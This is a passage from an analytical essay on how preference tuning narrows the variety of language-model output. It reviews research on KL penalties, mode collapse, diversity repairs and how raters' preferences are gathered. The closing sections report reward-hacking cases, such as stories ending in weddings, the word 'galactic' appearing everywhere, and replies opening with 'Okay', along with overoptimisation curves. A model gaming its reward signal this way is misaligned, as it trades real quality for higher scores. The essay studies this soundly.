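If 700 parents prefer the lighthouse story and 300 prefer the trickster tale, the odds at β = 0.1 are (7/3)¹⁰, so the assistant tells about 4,800 lighthouse stories for each trickster tale. The reward model has made no mistake here. It has recorded a 70% preference as a 70% preference, and the narrowing comes entirely from the exponent. (The calculation is the same if every parent wavers and picks the lighthouse story 70% of the time, because Bradley-Terry scores do not separate disagreement between people from indecision within them.)

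Slocum and colleagues also think that near-indifference leads to collapse. They argue that if a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the tuned model would still choose one of them nearly all the time. The table supports this only for a weak penalty. A 51/49 preference becomes about 60/40 at β = 0.1, which leaves both words in regular use, and about 98/2 at β = 0.01. For the model to use one word 95% of the time, raters would have to prefer it by about 57 to 43 at β = 0.1, but only by 50.7 to 49.3 at β = 0.01. If raters are exactly indifferent, tuning doesn't change the odds at any β.

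With a penalty as weak as β = 0.01, though, an error of less than one percentage point in the estimated preference is enough to turn a tie into near-certainty for one option. A slight but consistent leaning among raters, such as the typicality bias towards familiar text, would do the same. As evidence for their claim, Slocum and colleagues cite Kobak and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT favours became far more common in academic papers. That finding is weak support for this mechanism, because it shows that the model overuses certain words but not that raters were nearly indifferent between those words and their synonyms.

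The formula also predicts far more narrowing than researchers have observed. If raters had strong preferences between plots, DPO at these settings should have left Olmo 3 with one plot, yet it made the Instruct model's stories only somewhat more alike. Developers stop training long before a model reaches the optimum, and raters' preferences between plots may be weak compared with their preferences about fluency or length. The calculation shows that training tends to narrow output, but it gives little indication of how much a given model's output has narrowed.

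### When the reference model is already narrow

The reference model's odds are the other factor in the formula, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that they matter most when scores are equal. If two answers have the same score, the exponential terms cancel and the assistant keeps the reference model's ratio between them, even if the penalty is weakened. Suppose SFT has left the lighthouse story fifteen times as likely as the trickster tale. If raters like the two equally, the finished assistant will still tell fifteen lighthouse stories for each trickster tale.

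Most of Olmo 3's loss of variety in fiction came before preference tuning. Training on accurate preferences cannot restore variety lost in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) unless raters prefer the rarer stories. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has the same limitation, because it usually gives every correct answer a score of 1, so an unusual proof scores no higher than the standard one.

When two answers' scores differ, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the difference. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a score advantage of 0.1 makes an answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or more than 10⁴³ times. A higher-scoring answer that starts out rare can therefore become more likely than a common one if β is small enough. In one of their simulations, two good answers had scores of 0.75 and 1, and the lower-scoring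 one was nearly seven times as likely under the reference model. The two are equally likely when the difference in scores equals β times the difference in reference log probabilities, which happens at β ≈ 0.132. At β = 0.15 the common answer was still more likely, and at β = 0.10 the better one was. Adjusting β mostly changes which answer dominates, and only a narrow range of settings gives both a large share.

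Raising β can reduce the narrowing, but it also keeps the assistant close to the reference model in every other respect, including its bad answers. At β = 1 and with equal reference probabilities, an 80/20 preference between two answers produces an 80/20 split in the assistant's output. When GX-Chen and colleagues strengthened the penalty in a simulation, the model covered more of the good answers, but the share of low-scoring answers also rose. Without a penalty, models can exploit flaws in the reward signal. *SAGE*, which trains reasoning models using a reshaped reference distribution, keeps a penalty for this reason.

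Other researchers blame the kind of penalty. The usual one, reverse KL, averages over the assistant's answers, so dropping an answer that the reference model sometimes gives adds little to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it penalises the omission. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise the field's focus on reverse KL and argue that other divergences should be tried as a solution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* traces the narrowing of reasoning models to reverse KL's tendency to settle on one mode.

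GX-Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by working out the best solution under a forward KL penalty. It is π(y) = β π₀(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that exceeds the highest score by an amount that depends on β. This formula has no exponential, but outputs with equal scores still keep their probability ratio from the reference model, and probability still concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as β shrinks. Changing the penalty alone therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* goes further, because its method builds a new target distribution over groups of sampled solutions and trains the model to match it. Its success would be compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' diagnosis that the target is what matters.

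### Training without a penalty

If developers leave out the penalty, the objective is the average score, Σ π(y) R(y). A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value, so the best assistant always gives the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. If several answers tie for first place, every way of dividing the probability among them scores equally well, and the training process determines which division results.

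Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that process in a simplified setting where the model picks one answer from a fixed list. Each answer has an adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit. Training by gradient ascent changes answer i's logit at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is the answer's current probability and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its score minus the current average score. The factor pᵢ appears because the model samples common answers more often, and so gets more feedback on them. The ratio between two answers then changes according to

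d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a model outputs the lighthouse story 40% of the time, the trickster tale 20% of the time, and gibberish the remaining 40%. Both stories score 1 and gibberish scores 0. The average score is 0.6, so each story has an advantage of 0.4, but the lighthouse story's logit rises at a rate of 0.16 and the trickster tale's at 0.08. If we follow the equation until gibberish falls to 1%, the ratio between the stories grows from 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1. It keeps growing, more and more slowly, as the remaining gibberish disappears. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 2 to 1.

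Sinha and colleagues claim more than this equation supports. They say that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but if every answer on the list has the same score, every advantage is zero and the equation predicts no change. The feedback loop requires some worse answers to displace. They also say that the result holds regardless of KL regularisation, but a KL penalty changes the objective and restores the solution π*. The growth they call exponential slows as the leading answer approaches 100%, because its advantage shrinks towards zero. But they are right on their central point that, with no penalty and with bad answers to eliminate, training favours whichever good answer was more common at the start.

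An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that something similar can happen even with a penalty. They trained a small Qwen model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. Under the formula for the optimum, equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio. Some of the collapse must therefore have come from how training proceeded, through a feedback loop like Sinha and colleagues', through chance in sampling, or both.

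Another experiment by Sinha and colleagues more closely resembles story generation. In a grid world, an agent could reach either of two equally rewarded destinations, one by 35 routes and the other by seven. Under standard training, the agent reached both early on but soon went almost exclusively to the first. A model can tell a plot in many wordings, just as the agent can reach a destination by many routes. If a lighthouse story is easier to tell acceptably than a trickster tale, the lighthouse plot has an advantage before any rater expresses a preference.

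Turner and Einhorn (2023) made an earlier argument of this kind in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. In their toy example, a model continues "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Over four updates, the probability of "wedding" rises from 50% to 88%, and it keeps rising towards 100% because the updates reinforce the word repeatedly for the same reward. They proposed measuring each reward against what the model already expects from that word, so that the reinforcement eventually stops. The toy model then settles at about 63% "wedding".

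When Einhorn tried the change on a small network playing the prisoner's dilemma, the network did not collapse onto one strategy, but its behaviour varied between trials and may have been drifting towards random choice. A commenter also objected to the goal, arguing that a well-trained system should always choose ice cream over a slap in the face, and that keeping some probability on the slap would permanently make it perform worse. Any fix has to distinguish alternatives worth keeping from those that are just worse.

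### What scores for single answers leave out

A 2022 comment on *Mysteries of mode collapse*, usually attributed to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, identified a more basic limitation. The reward in RLHF is a function of a prompt and one answer, so it cannot depend on how the model's answers are distributed. But people's preferences do depend on that distribution. For example, a user who asks for ten drafts and keeps the best one has no use for ten copies of the same draft.

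Another commenter illustrated the problem with jokes. RLHF evaluates each conversation in isolation, so if one knock-knock joke is slightly better than any other the model knows, the model isn't penalised for telling it to everyone. The commenter cited an experiment in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.

A small calculation shows what goes missing. Suppose a parent wants two stories, and the assistant knows a lighthouse story worth 1 and a trickster tale worth 0.95. The parent also values variety, and gets an extra 0.5 if the two stories differ. If the assistant tells the lighthouse story with probability q each time, the expected value of the pair is

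2(0.95 + 0.05q) + 0.5 × 2q(1 − q)

The first part is the sum of the single-story values and is highest at q = 1. The whole expression is highest at q = 0.55, where the assistant tells the two stories almost equally often. An objective that only averages fixed scores cannot single out q = 0.55, because the average changes linearly with q and is therefore either highest at one end or the same everywhere. A KL penalty allows solutions in between, and a developer could choose scores that produce 55%. But those scores would depend on β and on the reference model, and would no longer measure how good each story is.

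According to the comment attributed to Christiano, this does not matter in every case. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model assigns it an 80% probability, the model should answer "Probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest. RLHF could also eventually learn a sensible mixture, according to the comment, though perhaps only with orders of magnitude more labels. This could happen if developers kept collecting comparisons during training, because raters who had grown tired of a story would start rating it lower.

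In the two-story example, both scores are right, and telling the better story more often does raise the average quality, so training hasn't exploited any error in the scores. The fault is in the specification, because the developer asked for the best average when the parent wanted the best pair of stories.

Supporters of the proxy explanation can reasonably reply that the specified objective is itself a proxy. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes an "objective mismatch" in RLHF, which occurs when developers assume that a reward model's scores track other things they care about, such as people's preferences in later evaluations. In the bedtime case, the average score of a story stands in for how well the assistant serves a family over several months. Training can raise that score while making the assistant serve the family less well.

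The reply is right as a matter of definition, since someone who counts the whole objective as the proxy can fairly say that training exploited it. But the proxy view then no longer implies that a more accurate reward model would restore the variety, which was the prediction that distinguished it from its rivals. In the example, the parent would still get the same story twice even if both scores were perfect. The remedies also still differ, because errors in scores require better data or a better reward model, while a missing term in the objective requires a different objective.

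### Repairs that change the objective

Slocum and colleagues propose a method called Soft Preference Learning, which starts from the observation that the KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards the assistant for spreading its probability widely (entropy), and it charges the assistant for giving answers that the reference model finds unlikely (cross-entropy). The method gives each job its own strength, α for the first and β for the second. The best solution becomes

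π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(R(y)/α)

When α = β, this is ordinary preference tuning. When α = 1 and the reference probabilities are equal, the assistant's odds match the raters' odds. For values of α between these two, the effect resembles raising the temperature on whole answers instead of word by word. Raising the ordinary word-by-word temperature quickly produces nonsense because a single absurd word can derail everything after it.

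The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant with DPO and with their method, then compared the two on every pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it beat every alternative way of sampling from the DPO model. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. With α at twice β, the names and relatives varied, but both stories the paper prints still show a distressed doctor with a gravely ill relative. The formula helps explain why the change was modest, since at β = 0.1 and α = 0.2 it still turns an 80/20 preference into odds of about 1,000 to 1.

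Past a certain point, more variety lowered quality, and the method worked best well short of proportional odds. On hard grade-school mathematics problems, where one success in 128 attempts counted as a solution, it outperformed DPO by 10%, but DPO was better on the easy and medium problems. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data explains part of the loss in quality. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset used for the chat experiments, and if much of that was random error, exaggerating the majority's preference removes mistakes, as a vote does. Another possible cause is that, at α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises reference probabilities to the power 0.1. A garbled answer that is a million times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model then becomes only about four times less likely, unless the reward model gives it a lower score.

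GX-Chen and colleagues designed their repair to cancel the reference model's imbalance among good answers. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers that pass, it takes the one the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z, and gives every other good answer y the adjusted score

R(z) + β(ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y))

The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Putting the adjusted score into the formula for π* cancels π₀(y), so every good answer gets the same probability. Answers below the threshold keep their original scores. The change takes two lines of code in a standard training algorithm and needs no separate measure of diversity.

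On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness. The results for open-ended requests are less clear. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 assistant on real user conversations and tested it on creative prompts. Without MARA, the same algorithm produced an average of 3.88 distinct kinds of answer. MARA raised this to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty, a difference about the size of the statistical uncertainty, and to 4.62 with a forward KL penalty. Scores from a second reward model, which was not used in training, also rose, while the training reward fell slightly, from 15.56 to 15.42 and 15.33. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, did not improve in either version. Ordinary training had reduced the number of distinct kinds of answer only from 4.01 to 3.88, so the experiment is a weak test of whether MARA could restore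 lost plots.

MARA also equalises the probabilities of texts rather than of ideas. If the lighthouse plot has a thousand good wordings and the trickster plot has ten, giving each wording equal probability still means that 99% of the stories use the lighthouse plot. This could be one reason why variety in wording improved in the experiment but variety in meaning did not. Another drawback is that every story above the threshold gets the same probability, whether it is excellent, barely acceptable, or a bad story that the reward model scored too highly.

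Sinha and colleagues correct for frequency at the level of outcomes. Their method, inverse probability scaling, samples a group of answers, counts how often each outcome occurs, and divides each outcome's reward by its frequency. In the simplified setting, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. They tested the method with a Gemma model on puzzles with several valid solutions. The share of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from under 10% to 61% for logical expressions.

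Those puzzles have a definite list of solutions, so a program can tell when two answers are the same. Stories have no such list, so anyone using the method on them would first have to decide whether a story about a lighthouse keeper and one about a lonely clockmaker have the same plot. Proportional probabilities also have a drawback when rewards are graded, because a story with half the reward of the best one would still appear half as often.

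All three repairs take their scores from judgements of single answers and change how training uses those scores. Developers could instead train or judge models on several answers at once. *Escaping the Mode*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with multiple answers, starts from questions such as medical diagnoses, where a user needs several plausible possibilities, ideally with a level of confidence for each. A commenter in the 2022 discussion suggested showing people three samples from each candidate model when a developer chooses the strength of the KL penalty. For tasks such as generating story ideas, the commenter expected people to choose a model that had stayed closer to its starting point.

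## Is the narrower output what people want?

For many requests, people clearly do want narrower output. In the 2022 example attributed to Christiano, a model that gives a claim an 80% chance of being true should answer "Probably" every time. Varying the answer would be worse even for a user who insisted on a yes or no. If the 80% is accurate, a model that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, while one that answers "yes" four times in five and "no" otherwise is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Varying the answer also hides the uncertainty, because someone who asks once sees only a "yes" or a "no".

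Consistency matters even more for safety, where even rare variation in a model's answers can be unwelcome. If a model refuses 99% of requests for instructions to make a nerve agent, someone who asks a hundred times still has a 63% chance of getting them at least once.

Much of a base model's variety is of this unhelpful sort. The model imitates whoever might plausibly have written the text, so the same question can get an expert's answer one time and a confused forum user's the next. The commenter who gave the "Probably" example noted that people who used base models usually lowered the temperature, or restricted sampling in some other way, to get more reasonable text. They were choosing narrower output even without preference tuning. Another commenter complained that RLHF loses the plurality of human goals. Someone replied that a user would rather pick the goal, or have the model balance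 several, than receive one drawn at random from web text.

Narrower output can also come with better code. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared programs by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet with human solutions to 100 easy problems from a competitive programming site. The models' programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution, and they ran faster and used less memory. They were also far more alike. A plagiarism detector scored the correct human solutions at zero on every problem and the models' correct solutions very high. A programmer who needs one working program loses nothing from this similarity, although Wu and colleagues warn that similar code at many companies could share security flaws.

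### More good answers in total

It is harder to argue that narrower output faithfully reflects what people want when the output is stories, because readers may want variety. But people want variety among good answers, and a model that seldom gives a good answer cannot supply much of it. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measured effective diversity, which counts only the variety among good answers.

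They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks by taking contest problems and removing the question. Each prompt describes only the input, such as a list of groups of four real numbers, and the model decides what the program should do with it. The researchers collected 32 programs per task from each model and ran them on a set of test inputs. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something every time. Two valid programs count as the same if they return identical results on every test, however differently they are written. In its simplest form, the measure is

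effective diversity = (number of distinct valid answers) / (number of answers sampled)

A model can know fewer kinds of good answer and still score higher. Suppose a base model can tell twenty kinds of good story, all equally likely, but only a tenth of its stories are any good. After tuning, it tells only eight kinds, but nine-tenths of its stories are good. If m is the number of kinds, g the share of good stories and n the number of stories sampled, the expected number of different good stories is

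m × (1 − (1 − g/m)ⁿ)

For 32 stories, this gives about 3.0 kinds of good story for the base model and 7.8 for the tuned one. The base model's good stories are still more varied relative to their number. It produces about three, nearly always of different kinds, while the tuned model produces about 29 and repeats each kind three or four times.

The result depends on how many stories are sampled. The base model catches up after about 100, and a thousand of its stories would include nearly all twenty kinds, compared with eight from the tuned model. But about 900 of those thousand stories would be bad. A parent looking for a few ideas is better off with the tuned model, while someone who can easily discard hundreds of bad stories is better off with the base model.

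Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at different stages of post-training and reported effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores and are conventionally called large above 0.8. On the programming tasks, preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than models with only SFT, with an effect size of 0.77. The effect size was 2.49 for models trained with reinforcement learning, but for DPO it was 0.39 and could have been chance. Preference-tuned models were less diverse on measures that ignored quality, and they repeated themselves more when only valid programs were compared, so the whole gain came from writing more programs that worked.

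One of the published formulas makes the size of that gain harder to interpret. It compares programs in pairs and counts a pair as different if one program works and the other does not. A model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score about 0.52, the same as a model that wrote 32 working programs, half of one kind and half of another. Some of the measured diversity could therefore come from mixing working and broken programs.

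For fiction, the researchers used 100 prompts from a creative writing collection. GPT-4.1 mini scored the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair of stories, both from 0 to 1. A pair's effective difference is the two quality scores multiplied together, then multiplied by 1 minus the similarity. Preference-tuned models were ahead of SFT models by 1.54 on this measure, but behind by 2.39 when the researchers left quality out.

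The two results are so far apart that much depends on how the judge scores quality. Two polished lighthouse stories with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.7 have an effective difference of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.24. Two rougher but very different stories, with quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2, get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If the judge had rated the rougher stories 0.6 for quality, they would have scored higher than the polished pair, at 0.29. The judge is also a post-trained model, and may favor the same kind of writing as the assistants. The programming result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on such a judge.

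Shypula and colleagues have weakened the simple complaint that preference tuning reduces the variety of good answers. A user who samples a few dozen answers can get more of that variety from a tuned model. This fits with the Olmo 3 assistants beating the base model in more than 97% of single-story comparisons. Shypula and colleagues' finding leaves open whether training could have raised quality without making the good answers more alike.

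### Which differences people notice

What counts as a different answer depends on the request. Jain and colleagues distinguish eight types of request, listed here with their examples.

| Type of request | Example | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
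| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided dice | Another option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Problem with many partly checkable solutions | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | Another strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or genre |
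| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another point of view |

Faithful reflection easily explains the first type but is least convincing for random choice. When janus asked text-davinci-002 to report the roll of a fair die, the model favoured the highest number. *Mysteries of mode collapse* remarks that if this is an extrapolation of human preferences, "it doesn't seem to be the ...". The model could produce a much more even spread, and did so when the prompt had it simulate a Python interpreter. The most likely explanation is that nobody expressed a preference about the spread, because a rater who sees one roll has no reason to object to a six.

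Jain and colleagues had 22 annotators compare 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers to check that the categories match what people notice. They left out the mathematical problems because the annotators were not proficient in mathematics. Half of the annotators marked each pair "same" or "different" according to whether a user would find the difference meaningful. The other half did the same but also saw the definition for that type of request. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so people seem to apply something like these distinctions without instruction.

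Language models that judged the pairs with the same definitions also agreed closely with the unguided annotators, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. For creative writing, though, the models' correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, and embedding distance did about as well, at 0.79. The annotators also agreed with one another least often on creative writing (74% of judgements), where the loss of diversity matters most.

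Jain and colleagues then used the categories to get more varied output from already trained assistants. In their method, task-dependent sampling, a model classifies the request and then receives an instruction specifying the kind of variety wanted. For a story, they tell the model to change the tone, genre, point of view, theme or structure. For a mathematical problem, they tell it that there is one correct answer and that it should use another method. The model either writes several answers at once or writes one and is then asked for another.

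The test covered five models and 344 prompts, with five answers to each. Generic requests for diversity produced an average of two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. Task-dependent sampling kept the answer to these questions the same for all three commercial models, and increased variety in the open-ended categories for all five models. When asked for a metaphor about time, for instance, the models had kept returning to rivers. The new instructions increased the area their answers covered on a two-dimensional map of meanings by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5.

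Whether this lowered quality depended on how the researchers measured it. A general-purpose reward model gave GPT-4o's more varied answers clearly lower scores. Language-model judges with a checklist for each prompt found almost no difference. Quality fell more noticeably in the two open-weight models, which classified only about half of the requests correctly.

These results partly support the faithful reflection view. If an assistant gives its best single answer by default and can still produce others, users who want variety can ask for it. But if variety reduces quality so little, it is hard to defend the narrow default as necessary for good answers. Many users also have no reason to ask, since they see only one story. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could write several different answers and return one of them, which would give different parents different stories without their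 having to ask.

### When a preference spreads too far

A preference that people really hold about one kind of text can serve them badly when a model applies it to another kind. Wu and colleagues found a clear example in book reviews. They took 742 books with ten Goodreads reviews each, had several models write ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to label every review positive or negative. Then they counted the books whose average was above 0.95, where 1 means every review was positive. One negative review in ten lowers the average to 0.9, so these books received only positive reviews.

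Among the human reviews, 2.8% of books received only praise. The share was 5.9% for the base model Llama 2, close to the human figure. It was 44.7% for Vicuna, which was made from Llama 2 by SFT, and 82.1% for Llama 2's chat version, which had RLHF. Every review by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was positive. When the prompt told the Llama 2 chat model to write as a particular person, its share fell to 58.1%, still about twenty times the human figure.

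The human figure is probably too low, because the classifier was only about 91% accurate on its own test data. If its errors were independent, it would label ten favourable reviews all correctly only about 40% of the time. Correcting for this would still leave a large gap. Wu and colleagues also conclude that RLHF reduces diversity the most, but Vicuna and the Llama 2 chat model were trained on different data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

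The researchers suggest that a general human preference for positive text has carried over to contexts where it is inappropriate. Raters may well prefer a positive review to a negative one when they see the two side by side. But a review helps someone decide what to read only if a bad book would have received a worse one. Reviews that praise every book don't help readers choose, even if each one is pleasant, well written and what a rater would pick.

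Unlike in book reviews, the qualities people prefer in code, such as correctness and speed, are the ones that make it useful. The claim that narrower output faithfully reflects what people want is therefore more convincing for some tasks than for others, and high ratings for individual answers cannot show which tasks those are.

### What raters get to compare

Raters usually see nothing that would show whether a model repeats itself. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers, with three to five people judging each pair. The two answers to each prompt came from different models. A rater could compare one model's story about a lighthouse with another model's story about a trickster, but could not tell that the first model wrote about a lighthouse for nearly everyone. Adding raters would not help,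 because each would still see only one answer from each model.

Raters' choices are also less consistent than a finished assistant's behaviour suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about people, participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everybody had a favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time, two independent choices would match at that same rate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

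Ten people are a small sample, and choices about memory may be unusually difficult. But if raters waver this much, an assistant that gives the favoured answer nearly every time produces output that reflects a stronger preference than the raters had. At the penalty strengths developers typically use, the best solution to the training problem turns an 80/20 preference into near-certainty, even though many of these raters might have been content with either answer.

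Raters can also disagree for reasons other than taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets by the reason raters disagreed. Often the prompt was vague and each answer dealt with a different valid reading of it. Other disagreements concerned length, formatting or how much expertise the answer assumed. In such cases, the better answer depends on who asked and why. If 60% of users mean one thing by a request and 40% mean another, an assistant that always follows the more common reading fails the 40%. Asking which they meant, or briefly covering both readings, might suit nearly everyone.

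The usual treatment of preference data hides disagreement among raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) criticises the practice of discarding disagreements as annotation errors, and adds that pairwise comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. If a developer removes the disputed comparisons, a model trained on the rest may fit that data perfectly and still misrepresent what the raters wanted.

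### Choosing between sets

Even if raters were consistent and unanimous, their choices between individual outputs would not show that they want a narrower range of outputs. A parent who picks the lighthouse story over each of three others might still rather have one of each than four lighthouse stories.

The direct way to find out whether people want narrower output is to have them choose between sets of answers. Shypula and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all measured sets of answers, but none of them asked people which set they preferred. The annotators in Jain and colleagues' study said whether two answers differed, not whether they wanted them to. The 2022 proposal to show people three samples from each candidate model comes closer, but its author only guessed at the result.

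A fairly simple experiment could test whether people want the narrower output. Some participants would score individual stories from two models, one more varied than the other. Others would see five stories from each model and choose which set to keep. If they chose the narrower set whenever its stories had the higher average score, that would be good evidence that the narrowing faithfully reflects their preferences. If they often chose the varied set despite its lower average, pairwise comparisons would be missing something that people want. By changing the gap in quality, researchers could also estimate how much quality people would give up for variety, which so far has only been assumed in worked examples.

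Participants' answers could depend on whether the instructions asked them to imagine all five stories going to their own child or to five different families. Someone might insist on variety in the first case and be indifferent in the second. Only the first answer would be about the quality of the service that person receives. Answers in the second case would show whether people care about variety in the culture around them when their own experience stays the same.

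### Raters, users and developers

"What people want" can refer to raters, users or developers, who do not always want the same thing. Raters follow instructions. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had to penalise answers in an unexpected language and check that code had enough comments and followed established style conventions, so their choices reflect both their own judgement and the wishes of whoever wrote the guidelines. The participants in Memory-Aware Reward Modeling, by contrast, said which answer they themselves would like to receive.

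Users, unlike both kinds of rater, use the model repeatedly. A rater's approval on first reading is good evidence that the output will suit the parent on the first night, but poor evidence that similar output will still suit them on the seventh.

Developers' published aims give little evidence that they want narrow output for its own sake. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to help people reason in ways that do not homogenise their views. That concern extends beyond opinion polls and politics, but it does not require Claude to tell different users different stories. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match this aim. If a Claude model does make people's views more alike, it is hard to argue that the company wanted that.

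OpenAI's position is less specific. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a version of the company's rules for model behaviour that stressed customisability and the freedom to explore, debate and create. A customisable assistant can give variety to users who ask for it and the same default to everyone else. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Variety is not one of them, but a model that always steered people towards the same ideas might do poorly on human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

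The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. While that guidance applied, OpenAI could have defended some uniformity of style as intended. That defence becomes weaker if its models still write in one recognisable style without the guidance.

Another change is relevant to the parent who has heard the same story all week. According to Newsroom America, a new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. An assistant that followed it well could notice that it had told this family six lighthouse stories and choose something else for the seventh night, but it would have no record of the stories it had told the other 999 families.

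## Does the narrowing come from exploiting a flawed proxy?

The clearest case of a model exploiting a flawed score was an accident at OpenAI. In 2022, janus recounted that researchers there had over-trained a GPT model on a score for positive sentiment, and the model came to end every story at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. It usually got there by a plausible route, but at least once it abandoned its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. A commenter suggested that the sentiment predictor was weak and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

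Training hard enough on even a perfect measure of cheerfulness would make the model settle on some event, so repetition alone would not make this proxy exploitation. It was exploitation because the stories got worse as their scores went up. A reader could see the problem from a single story that turned into a wedding halfway through.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Proxy exploitation is recognisable because the score keeps rising while people's judgement of the answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this under controlled conditions. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the results. They then optimised language models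 against each proxy and scored the new answers with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

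The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a reflects the initial gain from optimisation, and b reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, while the proxy score keeps rising. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. Most of the experiments used no KL penalty, and when Gao and colleagues added one, it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

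The pattern also appears in methods that don't use reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that tune on preferences directly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for training with written checklists. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

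Gao and colleagues did not measure diversity, but more recent work looks at both quality and repetition. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen assistant to write stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the assistant's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

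The researchers saw something similar when they trained a model to reply to counselling patients. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The model's quality score on a counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the largest decline was in the category that covers natural phrasing and avoiding repeated or formulaic language.

This result resembles the wedding party example, but with a modern assistant and a reward model trained on people's choices. It shows that proxy exploitation can narrow output severely, but not that the narrowing caused the drop in quality. The word "galactic" does not make a single story worse. Baldo and colleagues similarly note that "Okay" is harmless at the start of one reply but becomes a problem when most replies start with it. Some of what they call reward hacking is therefore a fault in the whole set of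 answers, which even an accurate score for single answers would miss.

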